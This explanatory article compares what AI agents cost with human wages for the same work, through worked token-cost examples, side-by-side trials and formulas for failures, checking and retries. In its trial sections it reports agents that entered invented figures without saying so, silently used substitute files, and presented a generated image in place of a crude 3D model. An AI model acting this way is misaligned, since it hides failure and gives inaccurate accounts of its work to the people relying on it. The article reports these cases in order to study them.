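# The cost of AI labor compared with human wages for the same work

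## What is being compared when AI cost is set against a wage?

The cost of AI labor is what someone pays for an AI system to do work that a person would otherwise be paid to do. AI systems now write software, answer customers and draft reports, so economists, companies and AI researchers compare that cost with the wage for the same work. They use the comparison to decide whether to hire or automate, to estimate how many AI workers the world's computers could run, and to forecast wages and growth. Published estimates range from under 1% of the human cost to more than the human cost, and most of the gap comes from differences in what they include.

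The *cost ratio* is the AI cost divided by the human cost for the same task. At a ratio of 0.1, the AI costs a tenth as much as the person, and above 1 the person is cheaper. An *hour-equivalent* is the amount of work a competent person does in one hour. A report that would take an analyst six hours is six hour-equivalents, even if a model writes it in four minutes.

### Tokens and agents

AI companies sell the use of language models by the token, the unit of text in which a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word. Companies charge more for output, the text a model produces, than for input, the text a customer sends. Some models also work through a problem in text that the customer never sees, which OpenAI bills as output.

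Anthropic's *Pricing* listed the Claude Opus 5.5 model at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in late November 2026. The stronger Claude Fable 5.2 cost twice as much. At the Opus rate, a 300-word question with a 600-word answer costs less than two cents. The total charge for running a trained model on a task is the task's *inference cost*. What a buyer pays may differ from what the provider spends to run the model, and the figures here and below are prices paid by buyers unless stated otherwise.

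The cost rises from two cents for an answer to dollars for a task when the model works as an *agent*, which means it runs in a loop with tools to carry out a task of many steps. In each round, the model reads the history of the job so far and chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The software adds the result to the history and sends the whole history to the model again. If every round adds *k* tokens, *n* rounds send *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. Fifty rounds of 1,000 tokens leave a history of 50,000 tokens, but the customer has sent nearly 1.3 million.

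Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money*, measured the token use of AI agents on 500 real software faults, with eight models making four attempts at each. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single coding question, and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Token use differed by up to 30 times between attempts at the same fault, though the most expensive of four attempts typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The more expensive attempts were not reliably more successful, and in many of them the agent kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

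Human working time also doesn't convert into tokens at a steady rate. Of the faults that experts expected to take under 15 minutes to fix, 6.7% used more tokens than the average fault in the over-an-hour group. Finding the AI cost of a task therefore requires running that task, or at least a similar one.

Providers reduce the cost of all that re-sending with *caching*. They keep the processed history for a while and charge less for reading it again. On Opus 5.5, cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens, a twentieth of the ordinary input price. Bai and colleagues found that input drove the cost of agents even with caching. But in 2,700 runs of the Kimi K3 model, Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper*, found that output was only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the spending, because 96.3% of the input came from the cache. The two results need not conflict, because the split between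 input and output spending depends on the price list and the share of cached text, as Smékal points out.

Using fewer tokens can lead to a bigger bill. In one experiment described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), removing 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned to an agent raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

### A 90-minute task, worked through

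Suppose a software developer would need 90 minutes to fix a fault, and an agent fixes it using 1.5 million tokens. This assumed count is plausible because two of the models that Bai and colleagues tested used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same faults. If the tokens divide up as they did in Smékal's runs, the agent uses 40,500 output tokens, about 1,405,500 input tokens from the cache and about 54,000 fresh input tokens.

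Opus 5.5 is a fair choice of model, since in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, the company recommends it as the starting point for most everyday coding. At its prices the output costs $0.81, the cached input $0.28 and the fresh input $0.22, which makes $1.31. (Anthropic charges a premium for storing text in the cache. Counting it would add about five cents.)

The median annual wage for US software developers was $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Over a standard year of 2,080 paid hours, that is $65.38 an hour, or $98 for the task.

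But an employer pays more than the wage. The *fully loaded wage* is pay plus benefits, payroll taxes and overhead, per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts the cost of professional workers in private industry at $72.99 an hour, of which $50.53 is wages. The total is 1.44 times the wage. At that ratio, the developer costs about $94 an hour, or $141 for the 90 minutes. The bureau counts paid leave, bonuses, insurance, pensions and payroll taxes, but not overhead such as the office, the laptop or the manager, so $141 is still somewhat low.

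The cost ratio is therefore $1.31 / $141, or about 0.009. Per hour-equivalent, the AI costs 87 cents and the developer $94.

### What each side can include

That ratio depends on several choices, most of them debatable. The table changes one choice at a time and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Change to the example | AI cost | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.31 | $141 | 0.009 |
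| Claude Fable 5.2 instead of Opus 5.5 | $2.33 | $141 | 0.017 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead of Opus 5.5 | $3.97 | $141 | 0.028 |
| No caching discount | $6.65 | $141 | 0.047 |
| 30 times the tokens | $39 | $141 | 0.28 |
| 20 web searches and an hour of agent hosting | $1.59 | $141 | 0.011 |
| $10 of experiment computing on both sides | $11.31 | $151 | 0.075 |
| 15 minutes of checking by a developer | $25 | $141 | 0.18 |
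| Median wage without benefits | $1.31 | $98 | 0.013 |
| Developer at the 10th percentile of pay | $1.31 | $86 | 0.015 |
| Developer at the 90th percentile of pay | $1.31 | $223 | 0.006 |
| Freelancer's fixed price of $60 | $1.31 | $60 | 0.022 |
| Expert's own quote of $400 | $1.31 | $400 | 0.003 |
| Insider who needs only 45 minutes | $1.31 | $71 | 0.019 |

The freelance price, the expert's quote, the experiment budget and the amounts of searching, checking and insider time are invented for illustration. The rest follows from published prices and wages.

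Switching models is less simple than the table suggests. The GPT-6 Astra row uses OpenAI's listed token prices ($10 for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output) and assumes the same 1.5 million tokens. But different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and write different amounts, so OpenAI advises customers to compare the cost of finishing a task, not the price per token. At the low end of Anthropic's price list, the small Haiku 5.5 model would process the example's tokens for about four cents, but it may well fail to fix the fault.

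Tools add little here. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and $0.08 for each hour that it hosts a running agent. Computing for experiments can add far more. An agent that has to train a small model to test an idea needs time on expensive processors, and so would a person doing the same job. Adding $10 of computing to both sides multiplies the ratio of AI cost to human cost by eight, because $10 is large next to the token bill and small next to the wage. Papers that leave out shared costs will therefore report a lower ratio than papers that include them, though neither choice is a mistake.

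Set-up includes choosing the agent software, connecting it to a company's files and describing the task. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* reports a roughly 2.5-fold spread in cost per finished feature between agent programs that ran the same model. Smékal found that cutting a full specification down to a bare user story raised token spending by 29.7%, with no measurable change in how often the agent succeeded. In the worked example, that increase is 39 cents, which buys about 15 seconds of the developer's time, so a longer specification is hardly ever worth writing for the token savings alone.

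When somebody has to check the result, the cost of their time likewise far exceeds the cost of the tokens. The 15 minutes in the table is based on the agent succeeding on its first attempt.

The human cost to use in the comparison depends on what the buyer would otherwise do. A company that would hire another developer saves the fully loaded wage. One that would post the job on a freelance site saves the freelancer's price, which may be much less than a US salary if the freelancer lives in a low-wage country. An expert's quote differs from both because it can include profit, liability and the hours spent finding clients.

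### How AlphaEval puts a wage on a task

Few tasks arrive with a wage attached, so researchers have to construct one. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, did this for 94 tasks from seven companies, among them screening job applicants, writing investment research and building phone apps. A language model first read each task and listed the professions it called for and the hours each would need. The researchers matched every profession to its official US occupation code and looked up the wage in Bureau of Labor Statistics data. They then multiplied:

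human cost = hourly wage × 1.3 for benefits × hours

Using the 25th and 75th percentiles of pay instead of a single wage gave a range for each task. Chinese wages were based on public salary data for Beijing and a multiplier of 1.45.

The 1.3 multiplier is probably too low. It comes from Bureau of Labor Statistics data on employer costs. In the latest release, *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026), benefits make up 30.0% of the total private employers pay, not 30% of wages. If wages are the other 70%, the multiplier is 1/0.7, or 1.43. In the worked example, this raises the cost from $127 to $141, which hardly changes the ratio.

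The hours matter much more. In a second stage, practitioners from each field corrected the model's estimates to between a third and about one and a half times the original figures. Software hours fell from 2,458 to 946, partly because a real developer would reuse code from one task in the next. Hours for one group of clinical-trial tasks rose from 86 to 132. The procurement expert did not correct the hours and instead set a rate of 213 yuan an hour, which implied a cut of two thirds. With the corrections, the 94 tasks came to 2,420 hours of work worth $154,000 to $231,000, compared with 3,240 hours worth $217,000 to $326,000 without them.

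So the least reliable number in a careful wage estimate is likely to be the hours a human would need. In software, a cost ratio based on a language model's unchecked estimate of those hours could be off by a factor of two or three, and the error there made AI look cheaper relative to human labor than it was.

### Whose 90 minutes?

Timing real people is the obvious remedy, and the best-known timings come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR uses them to compute a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to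 the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

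A cost comparison based on METR's task times depends on who did the timed work. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended highly ranked universities. But they have never seen the code before, took no part in earlier conversations about it, and work from the same written instructions as the AI. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and says that someone already familiar with the project would be quicker. A company that multiplies METR's hours by its own senior engineer's hourly pay overstates what the AI saves, because that engineer already knows the code and would need less time.

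If an insider could fix the example's fault in 45 minutes, the cost ratio doubles to 0.019. It rises to 0.36 if we also add 15 minutes of checking and value both people's time at the median wage without benefits. The ratio was 0.006 when we compared the agent with a 90th-percentile developer who receives benefits and takes the full 90 minutes, and counted no checking. The ratio therefore varies about sixtyfold, even though the same agent uses the same 1.5 million tokens.

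## What have side-by-side trials on the same tasks found?

The cost ratio for the 90-minute software task came from an assumed token count and an average wage. In a side-by-side trial, researchers give the same work to people and to AI agents, then compare the costs and judge the results. In these trials, the AI cost ranged from about 4% of the human cost to about the same amount. Some trials measure cost per attempt, successful or not, and others measure cost per hour, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

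### Short office tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 people with four AI agents on 16 computer tasks. The tasks included matching invoices, checking attendance records, writing a quarterly financial report and designing a company's landing page. For each task, the researchers hired three people with relevant experience through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The agents were OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a commercial agent called Manus, and two versions of the open-source program OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. All four are well behind the best agents of late 2026.

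The people charged $24.79 per task on average. OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, so the ratios of AI cost to human cost were 0.04 and 0.10. The OpenHands costs are per attempt, averaged over all 16 tasks, including the ones it got wrong. Wang and colleagues did not estimate costs for the other two agents.

The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of the agents' failures were hard to spot. One agent, asked to copy amounts from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, couldn't read the bills and entered plausible invented numbers without saying so. Another couldn't extract figures from the company reports it had received, so it used different files it found online. The freelancers sometimes did more than the instructions required. Two thirds of those who designed the landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as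 laptops, while every agent produced a page for laptops only.

If an agent succeeds half as often as a person, its cost ratio per success is twice its cost ratio per attempt. The two versions of OpenHands would then have ratios of about 0.08 and 0.19 per success, still much cheaper than a person. But these figures leave out the cost of checking the work, which is necessary because a spreadsheet of invented numbers looks much like a correct one.

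On tasks that both the agents and the humans completed, the agents also took 88.3% less time, or about seven minutes for each hour of human work.

Wang and colleagues let the freelancers use whatever tools they liked, and 24.5% of the human workflows included AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none. People who handed the whole task over to AI were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the output. So $24.79 is the price of a freelancer who has AI available, and the cost ratio might differ for people working without it.

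Wang and colleagues followed up on data analysis tasks that Manus, an AI agent, had failed because it got stuck finding the right files. A person, who could find the files easily, did that step, and Manus did the rest. In the example they describe, the result was correct and took 68.7% less time than a person working alone.

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, found a still lower ratio of AI cost to human cost, about 0.01. But Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) notes that this figure counts only the models' running time and usage charges.

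### Ten hours on a university network

Organizations pay penetration testers to look for security weaknesses in their systems. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these professionals and several AI agents on the same university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs a team of other models. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and seriousness.

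ARTEMIS ran in two configurations. One used GPT-5 throughout and cost $18.21 an hour. The other combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and cost $59 an hour. Lin and colleagues compared these costs with a US penetration tester's salary, which works out at about $60 an hour.

ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten human testers, using a mixed configuration that cost $59 an hour. It scored 95.2 points, against 111.4 for the best tester. The abstract reports this ranking alongside a cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester, but the $18 figure is for the GPT-5 configuration, which scored 53.2 and came seventh, ahead of five of the people. The second-place result therefore cost 98% of the human salary, and the seventh-place result cost 30%.

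An hour of ARTEMIS means an hour of running time, not the amount of work a person does in an hour. Comparing hourly rates is still reasonable because the researchers asked each tester for at least ten hours and scored only the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run. A buyer would learn much less from an hourly rate for OpenAI's Codex agent, which also ran GPT-5 but stopped in under 20 minutes and scored 38.6.

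Over ten hours, the GPT-5 version submitted 11 findings, of which 6 were valid, at a cost of about $30 per valid finding. The mixed version also submitted 11 findings, of which 9 were valid, at about $66 per valid finding. The ten testers made 69 valid findings, counting duplicates, which comes to $87 each if every tester worked exactly ten hours at $60 an hour. Per valid finding, the two AI versions therefore cost 0.35 and 0.75 times as much as the testers. These ratios weight trivial and critical weaknesses equally and leave out the time spent discarding false reports. Eight of the ten testers submitted no false reports.

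The ratios depend on how the cost of human labor is measured. Lin and colleagues paid each tester a flat $2,000, or $200 an hour for ten hours, and the two configurations cost 0.09 and 0.30 times as much. If human cost is instead measured as salary plus benefits, using the 1.44 multiplier for US professional workers, the ratios are 0.21 and 0.68.

The largest cost left out on the AI side is supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and a member of the university's IT department monitored the network. If one watcher costs $60 an hour, the ratios rise to 1.3 and 2.0, and both configurations cost more than a human tester. An ordinary customer might not pay for constant supervision, but few organizations would leave an agent alone on a network that people depend on, at least at first.

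### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

Most paid projects are larger than a $25 office task. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 240 complete freelance projects, including architectural plans, animated videos, product designs, games and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, built it. The average project cost $633 and took a professional 28.9 hours, while the medians were $200 and 11.5 hours.

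People had done these projects for pay before the researchers collected them. The human price is what the professional reported for the original job. The researchers paid separately, $41 on average, for a copy of the work. For projects from outside the freelance platforms, the creators supplied a value for their own labor. The prices are therefore closer to market prices than a wage estimate would be, but they are self-reported.

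An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

In the first round, in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Those projects had an average human price of $287, less than half the average for the whole set, so Manus "earned" only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Many of the agents' failures were basic. Some delivered corrupt files, and some sent an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

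Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from mid-2026, reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also leads the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also gave the agents more resources. Each agent now has a desktop with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticizes the work, and the first revises it until the critic has no more objections or the money runs out.

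The testers set spending limits of $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, up from $30 in the original tests, so that most projects would finish below the limit. An attempt by Fable 5 therefore costs at most $150, or 24% of the average human price. If every attempt cost that much and 15.8% succeeded, each accepted project would cost $949, or 1.5 times the average human price. The same calculation gives $600 for Opus 4.8 and $800 for GPT-5.5. The true figures are probably well below these, but the low success rate could cancel most of the apparent saving.

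The cost of an agent relative to a person also depends on the size of the project. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, and for those a $150 attempt costs at least 75% of the human price. For a $2,000 project, it costs 7.5%. Agents could lose this advantage if they failed more often on large projects, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as the human hours rose.

Mazeika and colleagues have their own measure of savings, called *autoflation*. For each project, they take the cheaper of the human price and the cost of the cheapest successful AI attempt. Then they add these up:

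autoflation = 1 − (total of the cheapest successful options) / (total of the human prices)

This formula gives a failed AI attempt an infinite cost, so it counts the project at the human price and leaves out what the buyer spent on the attempt. Autoflation is therefore the saving for a buyer who knows in advance which projects the AI will complete. Suppose people charge $600 for each of ten projects, an AI attempt at each costs $50, and only one attempt succeeds. Using the AI for that project and people for the other nine costs $5,450, so autoflation is 9.2%. But a buyer who tries the AI on all ten and then hires people for the nine failures pays $5,900 and saves 1.7%.

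SWE-Lancer, an earlier benchmark, covered only software work. Miserendino and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million in total, and measured how much of that money a model could earn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in their first tests, earned about $400,000. That score is now mainly of historical interest. It also isn't a cost ratio, because it includes the human price of the completed jobs but not the cost of running the model.

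### An employer's own standard

A client who accepts a logo or a video may be less demanding than an employer whose name goes on the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models against the standard it sets for its own staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met that standard. The six included the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

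For an October report from Epoch AI, Hong and Greg Burnham tested frontier models on open-ended tasks taken directly from the group's work and graded the results by hand. The models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed on the more open-ended parts. Even if AI costs much less than an employee for the well-defined parts, using it may save an employer little, because the employer must also pay an employee to do the rest.

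### Why the ratios differ

The Remote Labor Index rows in this table are upper bounds, based on the spending limits and the average project price.

| Trial | AI system | AI cost | Human price | Cost ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenHands with GPT-4o | $0.94 per attempt | $24.79, freelancers' charge | 0.04 | Less successful than freelancers |
| Wang and colleagues | OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | $2.39 per attempt | $24.79, freelancers' charge | 0.10 | Less successful than freelancers |
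| Lin and colleagues | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $18.21 per hour | $60, US salary | 0.30 | Seventh place |
| Lin and colleagues | ARTEMIS with mixed models | $59 per hour | $60, US salary | 0.98 | Second place |
| Lin and colleagues | ARTEMIS with mixed models | $590 for ten hours | $2,000, flat fee | 0.30 | Second place |
| Center for AI Safety | Claude Fable 5 | Up to $150 per attempt | $633, freelancers' reports | Up to 0.24 | 15.8% accepted |
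| Center for AI Safety | Claude Fable 5 | Up to $949 per accepted project | $633, freelancers' reports | Up to 1.5 | Accepted work only |
| Center for AI Safety | Claude Opus 4.8 | Up to $600 per accepted project | $633, freelancers' reports | Up to 0.95 | Accepted work only |

The human price alone can decide which side is cheaper. The average Remote Labor Index project works out at about $22 an hour. At the $72.99 an hour that a professional employee costs, 28.9 hours would come to about $2,100. Against this figure, the upper bound for an accepted project from Fable 5 falls from 1.5 to 0.45, so the same AI work could save money for a company that would use its own staff and lose money for one that would hire freelancers. (The freelance prices are also somewhat out of date. Most of the dated projects are from the past five years, and Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust for inflation.)

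The standard for accepting work affects measured costs about as much. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it to match their verdicts on earlier models. On GPT-5.5, the judge passed 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%. Using the judge's verdicts would lower the upper bound on GPT-5.5's cost per accepted project from $800 to $279. One GPT-5.5 submission suggests how such a discrepancy can arise. It included a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator instead of the submitted 3D model, and an evaluator had to open the 3D file to see that the model was crude. Wang and colleagues used programs to check the work at set points in each task, which is cheap and consistent but can fail to recognize correct work in an unexpected form.

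Both trials also left out some kinds of work. Wang and colleagues excluded communication and decision-making because they were studying agents that work alone. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, which rules out tutoring and project management. Employers pay salaries for that work too, so a ratio from either trial applies to tasks an agent can attempt by itself and can't simply be multiplied by a whole salary.

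## How much of the saving is left after failures and checking?

Most of the trials above include the cost of an AI attempt, but not the cost of checking the result or redoing the work when the attempt fails. OpenAI's GDPval figures differ widely depending on whether those costs are included.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from real work and supplied a finished version of each. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked AI output against the professional's version without knowing which was which. A comparison took over an hour, and two graders agreed only 71% of the time.

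The earlier ratio of about 0.01 comes from OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which reports that the models were roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts. For GPT-5, the paper reports 474 times cheaper. The expert's work cost $361 per task on average (404 minutes at the median wage for the occupation), so a GPT-5 attempt cost about 76 cents.

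But the graders took 109 minutes to assess the work, which costs $86 at the same wages. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore priced two ways of using a model. In one, an expert checks a single attempt and does the task by hand if the attempt isn't good enough. In the other, the expert requests new attempts until one passes. The table converts their results to cost ratios.

| Model | Attempts that pass | Ratio, AI cost only | Ratio, failures redone by hand | Ratio, retry until one passes |
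|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.0002 | 1.11 | 1.89 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 0.0008 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 0.0021 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 0.0021 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

GPT-5's 474-fold cost advantage over the expert shrinks to 1.18-fold or 1.63-fold after counting failures and checking. GPT-4o is the cheapest model per attempt, but using it costs more than having the expert work alone, because after most attempts the expert has to do the full $361 of work on top of an $86 check.

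These ratios depend a lot on what counts as good enough. The paper defines a pass as work that graders rated better than the expert's, but ties probably count too, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives almost the same score for GPT-5 (38.8%) and describes it as wins and ties combined. Employers accept plenty of work that is worse than an experienced professional's. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables and rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If the rest of the losing work also passes, GPT-5's pass rate rises from 39% to about 82%, and its ratios fall to 0.42 and 0.29.

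The $86 may also be too high for an ordinary check, because the graders were new to the task and compared at least two versions of it. The calculation leaves out the time a manager would often spend checking a human's work. On the other hand, GDPval gives the model a complete brief. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, so somebody has to spend time writing the full version.

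Models have improved since. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December 2025, at under 1% of the experts' cost according to OpenAI, and the top model in Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* scored roughly 74%. With a 74% pass rate, a $1 attempt and the same $86 check, the ratio of AI cost to expert cost would be 0.50 if an expert redid the failed work, or 0.33 if the model retried until it passed. Both scores predate the strongest models of late 2026. But even a model that always passed would have a ratio of about 0.24 if checking a $361 task still cost $86.

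### The two formulas

Let *M* be the cost of one AI attempt, *R* the cost of a human check, *H* the cost of a human doing the task, and *p* the chance that an attempt is accepted.

If a person redoes the failures, the buyer always pays for one attempt and one check, and pays for the human work with probability 1 − *p*:

cost with failures redone by hand = *M* + *R* + (1 − *p*)*H*

If the buyer retries instead, the first attempt and check are certain, the second happens with probability 1 − *p*, the third with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. The sum 1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + ... equals 1/*p*, so:

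cost with retries until accepted = (*M* + *R*)/*p*

Setting either cost below *H* and rearranging gives the same condition:

*p* > (*M* + *R*)/*H*

Under the formulas' assumptions, whenever one AI attempt is worth making, retrying is cheaper than redoing the failures by hand. In GDPval, the threshold for an attempt to be worth making is about 0.24, and GPT-4o falls below it while the other three models are above it.

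Suppose a task costs $400 by hand, an AI attempt costs $2, checking it costs $80, and half of all attempts pass. If a person redoes the failures, the average cost per task is 2 + 80 + 0.5 × 400 = $282. If the AI retries until it passes, the average is (2 + 80)/0.5 = $164. Failures and checking therefore reduce the AI's cost advantage from 200-fold to 1.4-fold in the first case and 2.4-fold in the second.

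| Change to the example | Failures redone by hand | Retry until accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | $282 (ratio 0.71) | $164 (0.41) |
| The AI is free | $280 (0.70) | $160 (0.40) |
| A check costs $40 | $242 (0.61) | $84 (0.21) |
| Three quarters of attempts pass | $182 (0.46) | $109 (0.27) |
| A tenth of attempts pass | $442 (1.11) | $820 (2.05) |

Halving the cost of a check saves $40 or $80 per task, while making the AI free saves almost nothing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds its model on this difference. In that model, cheap computing lowers the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on experienced people's time, which stays scarce. The paper also argues that hours of labor understate the cost of checking when the outcome takes years to appear. A venture capital partner may need only an afternoon to read an AI's investment recommendation,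 but after approving it is answerable for the result for years.

Where a program can do the checking, as with software that has good tests, *R* is close to zero and most of the raw advantage survives. In the example, retrying would then cost $4. (A contract that charges only for finished jobs is different. It moves the cost of failed attempts to the seller and leaves the buyer with the checking.)

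### Why the second attempt is worth less than the first

The retry formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, even after earlier failures. This is wrong if some tasks are harder than others, because the tasks still unsolved after one attempt are mostly the hard ones.

*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which the agent has a 90% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. The average is 50%, as in the $400 example. But after one failure, nine out of ten remaining tasks are hard ones, and a second attempt has only an 18% chance of success. This is below the break-even chance of 20.5% (82/400) in the $400 example, so the buyer should stop after one attempt and hand the failures to a person. Retrying until every task passes would take 5.6 attempts per task on average and cost $456, compared with $164 if every task had a 50%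 chance and $400 for the human.

Real agents show the same pattern. Huang took four recorded attempts by an agent running GPT-5 at each of 500 software faults, and calculated the results for a buyer who stopped at the first success. One attempt solved 59.7% of the faults. Four attempts solved 70.0%, compared with the 97% expected if every attempt at every fault had the same chance of success. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the average cost per solved fault from $0.70 to $1.32, and the extra faults solved by the fourth attempt cost $10.14 each.

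Even $10 is a low price for a repaired fault, but these figures leave out the cost of human checking. Second attempts were made on the 40.3% of faults that were still unsolved and fixed another 6.4% of all faults, or one extra fix for about every 6.3 attempts. If a developer spent 15 minutes checking each attempt, at the $94 an hour used earlier, the checks would cost about $148 per extra fix, which is more than the $141 it would cost to have the developer do the whole 90-minute job.

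Huang's retries give the model no information about the earlier failure. A professional who tells the model what was wrong may get better results, and Patwardhan and colleagues think their own retry formula underestimates the saving for this reason. The formula probably also overestimates the saving in another respect, because it uses one average pass rate even though models won more often on GDPval's short tasks than on its long ones.

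The formulas also assume that failed attempts cost the same as successful ones. *Vero* (2026) tested whether agents can build software with machine-checked proofs that it is correct. With GPT-5.5, the typical unfinished run cost $53 and the typical complete solution cost $43. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were $15 and $9. Some of these costs are estimates, because runs that hit the time limit stopped before reporting their usage. Agents that succeeded tended to finish early, while the others spent the rest of their budget on proofs they never completed. When the two costs differ, the AI cost per success is the cost of a success plus (1 − *p*)/*p* times the cost of a failure. At a 50% success rate, that is $96 for GPT-5.5, compared with $86 if every run cost $43.

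### Errors the reviewer misses

The comparison so far assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) instead models the chance of catching an error as rising with the effort a worker puts into checking. If the AI is less reliable than the worker, delegating without checking can produce worse results than the worker would have.

The same idea fits into the cost formula. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one, and *D* the damage done by a wrong result that gets through. For a single attempt with caught failures redone by hand:

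expected cost = *M* + *R* + (1 − *q*)*cH* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)*D*

In the $400 example, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors brings the cost to $262 plus 5% of *D*, the damage from an undetected error. If that damage is left out, careless checking appears to save money, because the reviewer sends back fewer bad results and the cost drops from $282 to $262. The AI route is cheaper than the human only if an undetected error costs less than $2,760.

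Retrying has the same break-even point, but 9% of the accepted results are wrong, compared with 5% when a person redoes the failures, because each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted.

In GDPval, experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That's a little under 2% of all its work. If a reviewer caught nine out of ten of these, GPT-5's saving of about $54 per task (with failures redone by hand) would disappear once each missed error cost about $30,000. People make dangerous mistakes too, and a full comparison would add their expected damage to *H*. That damage can't be calculated from GDPval's data, because Patwardhan and colleagues did not measure how often the human versions were unusable.

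### The half-life model

The chance of success also depends on how long the task is. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple rule fitted METR's results fairly well. For every minute of work that the task would take a human, the agent has the same chance of failing. If *t* is the human length of the task and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, then:

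chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive material. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to complete both. Ord suggests that long tasks are series of smaller ones, that failing any of these fails the whole task, and that the agents he studied were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

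Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, turned this into a cost model. Say the agent costs *a* per hour-equivalent and the person costs *w* per hour. One attempt costs *at*, and a success takes 2^(*t*/*h*) attempts on average. The human cost is just *wt*. Ignoring checks:

cost ratio = (*a*/*w*) × 2^(*t*/*h*)

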